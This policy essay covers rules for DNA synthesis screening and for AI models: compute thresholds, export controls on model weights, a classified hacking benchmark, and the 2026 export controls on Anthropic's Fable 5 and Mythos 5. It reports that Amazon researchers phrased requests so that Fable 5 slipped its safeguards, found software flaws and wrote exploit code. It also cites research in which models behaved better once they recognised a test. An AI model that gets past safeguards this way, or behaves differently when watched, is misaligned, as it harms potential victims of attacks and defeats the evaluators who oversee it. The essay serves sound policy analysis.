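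Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that the November policy will also create a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarizes a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do everything it must in so short a time. NTI reports that the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding. If NIST verified only a few screening services before October 2027, grant recipients might have few suppliers to choose from.

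Foreign suppliers are harder to regulate. A tube of DNA is easy to mail, and a customs officer can't see which sequence it contains. The United States can require a foreign company to screen orders from American customers, but it may struggle to punish one with no American offices or assets. It has even less influence over a sale between two foreign companies. If American providers had to screen every foreign order, some overseas customers might switch to suppliers that don't screen.

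Hopkins expects access to the American market to help extend screening to customers elsewhere, because a supplier that screens orders for American customers may find it simpler to screen everyone's. This seems most likely for companies with many American customers. The United Kingdom issued its own guidance for providers and users in October 2024, and New Zealand has considered legislation that would also cover machine makers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed screening duties as part of an EU Biotech Act, which would bind companies directly once adopted, unlike the British guidance.

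Even worldwide screening of DNA orders would leave other ways to make dangerous DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering a synthetic strand, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Gronvall also notes that the November policy covers only new synthesizers. It encourages makers to buy back or exchange older machines but doesn't require them to, so machines already in laboratories could remain outside the policy for years.

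### The conditions for a double check

The first check depends on a reliable connection between a sequence and its danger. Biologists have cataloged the genes of known pathogens, so the software has something more definite to match than the shapes of gun parts. The connection is weaker for new sequences. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that current tools could miss some dangerous sequences designed with AI.

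The second check works only if customers can show who they are and why they want the product. Most buyers of DNA work for institutions that can vouch for them, and only orders containing a sequence of concern need close questioning. A provider can spend an hour on one order in a thousand, but not on every order. The check is hardest on legitimate customers without such an institution, such as amateur biologists and new companies, who may look much like the people the provider is trying to stop.

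Screening also works only if enough suppliers take part. If nine out of ten screen properly, a determined customer needs to find only the tenth. Monrad and colleagues therefore want public policies and disclosures to leave some uncertainty about which suppliers might let an order through. California reduces that uncertainty by requiring companies to post their compliance online, which helps honest buyers find a careful supplier but also makes it easier to notice which companies haven't posted.

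Finally, the provider needs time to ask questions before it hands anything over. IFP cites a quote of $7,500 and 40 business days for a strand of about 12,000 bases. A two-day delay for questions would hardly matter to that customer, but it would matter much more to someone who bought a benchtop synthesizer to avoid waiting. A service that answers requests within seconds would have to decide nearly all of them automatically.

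## Listing AI models by computing power or capability

A DNA provider has to judge every order. A government could avoid judging each request to an AI model by writing a specification, as it does for mills, and controlling every model that meets it. Governments have tried specifying the amount of computing used to train a model and, more recently, the model's performance on a test.

### Counting training operations

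Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. For a language model, engineers estimate it with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. To process a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. During training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

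Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the developer then has extra duties. This model is above that threshold but well below 10²⁶, the figure used in American export rules and California's frontier AI law, both from 2025.

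The formula counts only the parameters used for each token. Many recent models send each token through a small part of the network, which reduces the computation needed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them per token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Lines crossed |
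|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | None |
| Example above | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Larger example | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ |

An inspector could check the total number of training operations against the hardware. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and in practice it performs perhaps 40 percent of that during training. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to perform 10²⁶ operations. If an hour on one chip costs $2, the run would cost about $140 million.

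A developer whose model exceeds the European threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

### The American entry for model weights

The United States put model weights on the Commerce Control List a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created ECCN 4E091, an entry in the list's category for computers. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The Bureau worried that such models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also pointed out that thieves can copy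 stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly.

Exporting these weights to any destination required a license, but companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany, could use an exception. They could also store the weights in other countries that were not under an arms embargo, if the data center was secure enough.

Under one security condition, if a connection was fast enough for someone to copy a model's weights out within six months, the data center could offer access only through a narrow interface that it had reviewed for the risk of such copying. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up 800 gigabytes, so copying them in six months requires only about 51 kilobytes a second, far less than an ordinary home internet connection can carry.

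The rule also covered weights produced abroad on controlled American chips. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in a policy database, shows that modified weights stayed under control, including weights that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of examples. Approved data centers outside the partner countries could not train a listed model from scratch, but they could fine-tune one with up to 25 percent of the operations in its original training. For a model at the American threshold, that is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the amount that triggers the European presumption.

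A developer needed a license to send secret weights to a Brazilian company, but anyone could still publish weights online without one, even though the Chinese military could then download them. This followed the Bureau's general practice of not requiring licenses for open weights. Customers abroad could also still use hosted models. The entry could therefore protect an American company's secrets from theft, but it did little about what customers did with a model.

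Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The web version of the release said Commerce had "announced" the rule's rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one.

An agency can't repeal a regulation by announcing that it won't enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued that May, concluded that Commerce's rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only described how it would use its enforcement discretion. Under GAO's reading, a company that sent covered weights abroad without a license was still breaking the rule. The law firm Pillsbury,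 which reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested the decision, warned that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take.

Commerce was slow to remove the entry. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau sent a rule rescinding parts of the framework to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew the rule about two weeks later. The entry was still formally on the list in June, when Commerce restricted two Anthropic models by letter. Commerce removed it on November 19, 2026, in the rule on remote access to chips.

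ECCN 4E091 lasted 22 months, and the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that nobody had enforced the framework that created it. We therefore can't tell from this episode whether licensing would have kept model weights from the people it was meant to exclude, or how much it would have cost developers.

### A classified test of hacking ability

The Trump administration next specified models by what they can do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The president was due to sign an order in response on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had raised concerns. The president privately signed an order on June 2, which *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes as a scaled-back version.

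Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together, and the public may get access later than the partners do.

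A toolmaker can read the entry for machine tools, measure its mill and work out whether it needs a license. If the test for an AI model is classified, the developer can't do this and has to ask the government. Keeping the test secret makes sense because published questions tend to end up in training data, which inflates scores, and because a collection of realistic hacking tasks could help attackers. But a developer that disagrees with the result may struggle to show that the test was wrong.

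The benchmark also measures only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model. It adds that the framework could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if reviewers need more than 30 days. Storing sensitive details about the best models in federal computer systems would also give hackers a new target.

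### Voluntary review or a license in practice

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days after the president signed it, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had requested this limit. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

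*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though none does alone. OpenAI agreed to the request, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the same author, noted in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

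Secrecy makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. It doesn't claim that this has happened, and it concedes that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. It wants Congress to create a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

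The administration responds that the system is voluntary. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), the White House contrasts working "hand-in-hand with American industry" with the top-down approach it attributes to President Biden. The order does not penalize developers that release a model without a review. BGR agrees that the order creates no new mandatory rules and calls the framework a workable starting point. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), also calls the order voluntary in form, but describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

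The administration's reading of the order's text is more convincing, because the disclaimer says only that this section of the order doesn't authorize licensing. A later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, which would include export control. But the critics make a stronger case about what developers face. OpenAI waited for official approval before a broad launch, as a license applicant does, but it had no published criteria to meet, unlike an applicant for an export license.

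Others think the order is too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order contains the structure of a workable system but should have been mandatory. This view is compatible with the licensing criticism, since a statute could both make review compulsory and limit what officials may demand.

### Why models are harder to specify than mills

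A mill's axes and accuracy barely change after it leaves the factory, but a developer can change an AI model's abilities with a little more training. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 models describes training a version of its V3 model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers as the model attempts many problems. During this training, the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent.

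DeepSeek later reported that this extra training took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 percent of what V3 had needed. The 2025 export rule would have let an approved data center do more than six times as much fine-tuning, relative to the original training, without special permission. The computing power used for the whole project was also well below the European threshold.

Users can improve results without changing the weights. In the same experiment, the score rose to 86.7 percent when the researchers had the model answer each question 64 times and took its most common answer. Better prompts and tools can also help. For example, a model that can run programs can test its own code and fix mistakes. A test of the model alone may therefore underestimate what a user can do with it.

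A further problem for testers is that an AI model, unlike a milling machine, may behave differently during a test. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, found that models sometimes recognized a test and misbehaved less because of it.

Training compute avoids these testing problems, but it predicts ability only loosely. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b, which nearly matched a leading closed model on a biological test, took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. Even if every chip had run at full 16-bit speed throughout, training would have used about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, still below the European threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also attributes much recent progress to techniques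 developers apply after the initial training.

Compute thresholds also become outdated. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models cross an old threshold, as happens with mills, so it can cover some harmless models. Better training methods also let new models reach a given ability with less compute, so the threshold can miss some dangerous ones. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations one year would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ two years later.

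### Compute as a first filter

Compute still has one big advantage over capability, because a developer knows it in advance. A company planning a training run of 10²⁶ operations has to arrange for tens of thousands of chips and can notify a regulator before the run starts. Nobody can test the model's hacking ability until the model exists, and by then an employee or intruder may already be able to steal it.

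The computing power used to train a model is also easy to calculate. A university laboratory with a few hundred chips can work out in minutes that its model is below the threshold, without paying for a classified test or telling the government about its research. A single training run at the American threshold costs roughly $140 million, so the threshold affects only a few wealthy companies.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, not as the sole basis for deciding what a developer must do. A developer whose training run exceeded a compute threshold would report the run and test the finished model, and only the test results could lead to restrictions. The filter would catch some harmless models, which would have to be tested but would not be banned.

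Missing a dangerous model is the more serious mistake. R1 and gpt-oss-120b suggest that capable models can fall below either threshold, so a regulator would also need the power to list a model because of its abilities, as the European Commission can. The regulator would have to learn about such a model from published results, outside researchers or the developer. California's law partly closes one gap by counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training, but this would have made little difference for R1 because its extra training was so small.

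An AI model would also need a new capability test after each substantial round of training, conducted with the tools its users will have. A recheck every eighteen months, as for a mill near a threshold, would not be enough.

### Whether model weights are speech

Requiring a license for model weights may also conflict with the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, and lower courts have mostly distinguished between code that people read and code that only operates a machine.

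In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher, who favor licensing dangerous models, think the Constitution probably doesn't protect model weights. They rely partly on a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program whose author needed a government license to export it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the readable source code as expression but did not extend this to object code, the version a computer runs. Weights look more like object code, because nobody communicates by discussing trillions of separate numbers. But Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms for training a model, because engineers write, read and debate them.

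The Third Circuit's ruling on files for 3D-printed guns supports the same distinction. A developer seeking protection for weights would probably have to explain what the weights express, as the court expected of the company that published the gun files.

The opposing argument is that a language model's function is to produce language, so its functional and expressive parts are inseparable. Researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work. Mark and Scher also accept that the text people write with a model is probably protected as their own speech, and restricting weights could prevent people from writing it. The Supreme Court has been suspicious of such indirect burdens, and in 1983 it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

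If weights are speech, requiring a license to release them is a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it happens. Courts can accept a licensing system for speech if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts, and if the government has to justify each refusal. If a court treated the unpublished framework as mandatory, the framework would have trouble meeting the requirement for clear standards. ECCN 4E091 was much safer because it used a numerical threshold and exempted everyone who wanted to publish their weights.

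The choice of specification also affects how strictly a court would review the rule. A compute threshold doesn't depend on what a model says, and courts are more lenient with rules that ignore content. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon is based on the content of its answers, so a court might require the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet this standard for biological weapons. They cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without proof that an attack was imminent. They are less confident about abstract risks, such as people losing control of AI.

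Rules on open weights would face the hardest challenge, since the purpose of releasing weights is to publish them. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the basic First Amendment question unsettled but recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system anyway. This seems sensible, because protections such as published standards and a right of appeal would also answer much of the criticism of the current framework.

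Even if the government wins a court order against publication, the information may still spread. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information. A developer's model weights would be even harder to contain, because anyone who had downloaded them before the judge ruled could post another copy.

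## Export controls on access to an AI model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners to help them defend software and networks. By the end of June 12, the company had shut off both versions for all customers worldwide because the Commerce Department had put them under export control.

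The department did this with an "is informed" letter rather than the unenforced list entry for model weights. The letter also restricted more than the entry, which had left foreign customers free to use hosted models.

### The letter and the shutdown

The dispute began with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 would identify software flaws, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of this, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had several calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

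In the letter, which Anthropic received on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in California, unless they were US permanent residents.

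Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, set out in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was Section 4817 of the 2018 export statute, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used this power, according to an expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second was Section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia and certain other countries.

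Each ground has a weakness. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter covered Canadians as well as Russians. Section 4817 has no such list, but two Democrats and two Republicans in the House thought it required public notice and consultation between agencies. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had done either. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first.

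Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026). This reasonably describes how "is informed" letters usually work, since the other departments that review license applications don't have to approve them. But it doesn't settle whether Commerce can skip the consultation when it also relies on Section 4817.

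Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but a French engineer living in Texas may have an American address, phone number and bank card. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, who did not need a license to use them. Its other models stayed available.

### Partial exemption and withdrawal

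In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. He also allowed Anthropic's own foreign employees to use the model again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed under the original restriction.

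On June 30 Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for bringing it back and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing.

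Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The company reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The episode therefore affected what ordinary users could do with Fable 5 even after the controls ended.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. It sued on June 23, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order because Commerce had allegedly exceeded its powers under the export statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The judge never ruled on whether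 the order was lawful.

### Disputed motives

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's account, as given by David Sacks. According to Sacks, a trusted partner showed officials a serious bypass, the officials asked Anthropic to fix it or take the model down, and Anthropic refused. He accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds that five other companies also found a workaround, which supposedly gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

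Anthropic replied that the technique exposed nothing unique to its new models. It tried the same tasks on older and cheaper models, and all of them could write the single piece of exploit code in Amazon's report. Several, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could also find the same flaws. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

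The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Amodei's calls with officials suggest that the company at least knew the officials were worried. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

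Some people suspected that the June order was retaliation. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. In August, a federal judge struck down the blacklisting and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

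That ruling concerned another department's decision, so it is only weak evidence about Commerce's motives. Kessler told the House committee that the June letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and said that such assessments come from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Outsiders can't tell without the evaluation whether officials saw a danger that Anthropic played down or treated an ordinary flaw as an emergency.

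### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department can require an export license only for something that counts as an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things that a control on an AI model could cover.

| What the rule controls | What the foreign person gets | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | No list entry since November 2026 |
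| Outputs | An answer containing controlled information | Someone must identify the controlled answers |
| Access | The ability to ask questions | Remote use has not normally counted as an export |

Rozenshtein thinks export controls fit model weights most easily, because the weights are the technology itself. But a rule about weights would barely affect customers, who never receive them. It would mainly affect foreign researchers inside the company, including some who are needed to repair the safeguards. The June letter covered access, which was new.

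Commerce had already decided that renting out computing power is not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) explained that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider did not have to ask customers their nationality. A 2011 opinion dealt with cloud companies' foreign staff, according to DeButts (2014), which summarizes the three opinions.

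The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest to AI. It concerned customers who used software on a company's servers without downloading it. The Bureau found that this was not an export of software, even if the software was a controlled encryption program and the user was a foreign government. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

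These opinions give a developer more help on whether export controls cover access to a model than on whether they cover the model's answers. Someone who uses Fable 5 doesn't receive the program, just as a cloud customer doesn't. But the cloud customer gets back its own data after processing, whereas a person who types one sentence into an AI model may get back technical information they never had. The Bureau also assumed in its 2009 opinion that the provider couldn't see what its customers were doing, and it warned that different facts could lead to different obligations.

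A further obstacle to controlling access by foreigners inside the United States is that the deemed export rule applies to the "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau explained that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees an answer but not the weights, the architecture or the source code.

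Commerce could respond that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by collecting a great many of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to object code, which the deemed export rule leaves out even though an engineer can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct source code from it. Distillation gives Commerce a reason to worry about accounts that send millions of questions, but it is a poor reason to cut off a Canadian paralegal who sends twenty.

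The House of Representatives has also acted as if Commerce lacked the power to regulate remote access. On January 12, 2026, it voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would grant that power, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition includes access through negligence, though criminal liability would still require proof of intent.

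In June the bill's sponsor also offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Lawler, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Mayer Brown treats Lawler's bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote access. A court might give that inference limited weight, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has. But Commerce's own actions also suggest that existing law doesn't cover remote access. When it restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers in November, it regulated chip shipments and still didn't treat renting out computing power as an export.

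Other laws would not obviously have worked better. Treasury sanctions already restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a temporary list entry, in the series it used for satellite-image software in 2020. Every developer would then at least know which technical features worried the government. Even with an entry for a model, it would still be unclear whether using the model over the internet is an export.

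### When an answer is controlled information

The government has a firmer legal basis for controlling particular answers. Export law covers the information needed to make a controlled item, whether a person or an AI model wrote it, and the State Department's rules on "technical data" about weapons work the same way. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives the example of a missile guidance schematic, which is as dangerous when it comes from a chatbot as when it comes from a leaked document.

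The Law Reform Institute tested whether public models could produce such information. It worked with an expert who had helped the State Department decide which products belong on the Munitions List. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of weapons and did not try to get around any safeguards. Every model produced information that the State Department's rules would probably control, in at least one category.

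The test was a proof of concept. The institute didn't build anything from the answers, so it doesn't know whether they would have worked. It kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone repeat the test, so outsiders can't check the classifications, which were an expert's judgment and not an official ruling. A result of "at least one category" also doesn't show how often the models gave controlled answers. The test predates the much more capable models of 2026, so it may understate what a user could now obtain.

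Export law generally excludes published information, and a model's answers will often only repeat what is already on the internet. But a model can also combine facts from many places into instructions that nobody has published. The State Department's exclusion is narrower than Commerce's and depends on publication through specific channels, such as bookshops and libraries. An answer sent to one user isn't published merely because anyone could have asked the same question.

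This theory doesn't justify the June letter. Lutnick required a license for the two models as a whole, without identifying any controlled answers or the listed items they would help someone develop. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would have to rely on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends again on the disputed facts about Amazon's bypass.

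### The exporter and the time available

If a model's answer is an export, someone has to be the exporter and get the license. The user can't be the exporter, because the user receives the information. Just Security concludes that the best candidate is the company that developed the model and gave the user access, since it controls what the model sends out. Civil liability for export violations doesn't require fault, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

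The 2009 cloud opinion, by contrast, held that a provider of rented computers is not the exporter when customers send abroad data they have produced, because the customers get the main benefit. That makes sense when customers run their own programs, but a developer that supplies the technical knowledge has a weaker argument that it is not the exporter.

Responsibility is less clear when another company stands between the model's developer and the user. Suppose a Dutch firm builds an engineering assistant on an American model, and one of its customers in Shenzhen asks about radar components. The American developer sends the answer to the Netherlands and may know only the Dutch firm. The Dutch firm knows the customer but can't change the model. A workable rule would have to divide responsibility between them, perhaps by requiring the firm to identify its customers and the developer to filter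 the answers.

The exporter would then have to classify each answer before sending it. The same answer might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality and location. Even if they are honest, an expert may need hours to decide whether technical information is controlled and whether it has already been published.

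Suppose a developer's models give a billion answers a day and an automatic filter flags one in 100,000. If an expert needs two hours to classify each flagged answer, the day's work would be:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10,000 answers

10,000 × 2 hours = 20,000 hours

That is a full day's work for 2,500 experts, and users would not wait. The developer could refuse every flagged request, but export controls cover so much of aerospace, electronics and manufacturing that a cautious filter would block many students and engineers. Some would switch to foreign models with no such filter.

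Just Security therefore recommends concentrating on the most sensitive technologies and accepting that some controlled answers will get through. It also recommends that officials consider whether foreign models can give the same answers. Accepting some failures seems right, because a rule that demanded perfection would force a developer to break the law or withdraw the model. The rules are easier to apply inside a developer's offices, where it can check employees' nationality, record what they ask and restrict access to unreleased models, as universities and defense companies already do with controlled research.

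### Catch-all rules and anonymous users

CSET argued in the early debate over language models that the catch-all rules and Section 744.6, which bans Americans from supporting weapons programs, already gave the government much of the power it needed. Section 744.6 is especially useful because it applies even when nothing is exported. The Bureau confirmed in 2009 that the section applies to cloud services, even though the services themselves fall outside the regulations.

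CSET adds that these rules raise fewer free-speech problems than a ban on publishing a model, because they restrict what people do for a weapons program, not what they publish. In December 2022 Congress also let Commerce extend the restrictions to cover Americans' support for any foreign military, security or intelligence service. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that in 2025 the Bureau warned companies that they could need a license to provide advanced chips for training AI models that might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

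Export controls are difficult to apply to model access when liability depends on what the developer knows. Suppose a customer opens an account in the name of a foreign missile institute and asks for help with a guidance system. If the developer's staff read this and keep serving the customer, they have a serious legal problem. Now suppose another person opens five accounts with throwaway email addresses, hides their location, and asks separate questions about heat-resistant materials, vibration and fuel pumps, any of which a student could ask. The developer is helping the same kind of project, but probably doesn't know it in the legal sense.

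If a classifier flags a conversation as possible weapons work and no employee looks at it, it is unclear whether the company was aware of a "high probability" of the forbidden use. Treating the company as aware would encourage developers to monitor less, while treating it as unaware would let them collect warnings and do nothing. The ban on deliberate blindness helps with a developer that turns its monitoring off, but it doesn't set how many flagged conversations a company must review.

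Commerce can remove the doubt by telling a developer that a particular customer is dangerous, but it needs a name or an account to do that, and it has neither for the anonymous user with five accounts. The June letter avoided this difficulty by restricting every foreign person, which led to a worldwide shutdown. The existing rules would have been enough for the known missile institute, but they help with the anonymous user only after the developer has found out more about who that user is.

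### Open weights and the remaining chokepoints

None of these rules has much effect once a developer publishes a model's weights. The export regulations generally do not cover published technology and software. Section 744.6 still applies to Americans who use a downloaded model to help a foreign weapons program, but no host can see how they use it.

The strongest open models now come from China, where publishers are not directly subject to American law. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released its weights eleven days later. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures place it within one generation of the leading American models. CNAS (2026), a Washington research center, reports that Chinese models have weak safeguards and that, in a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

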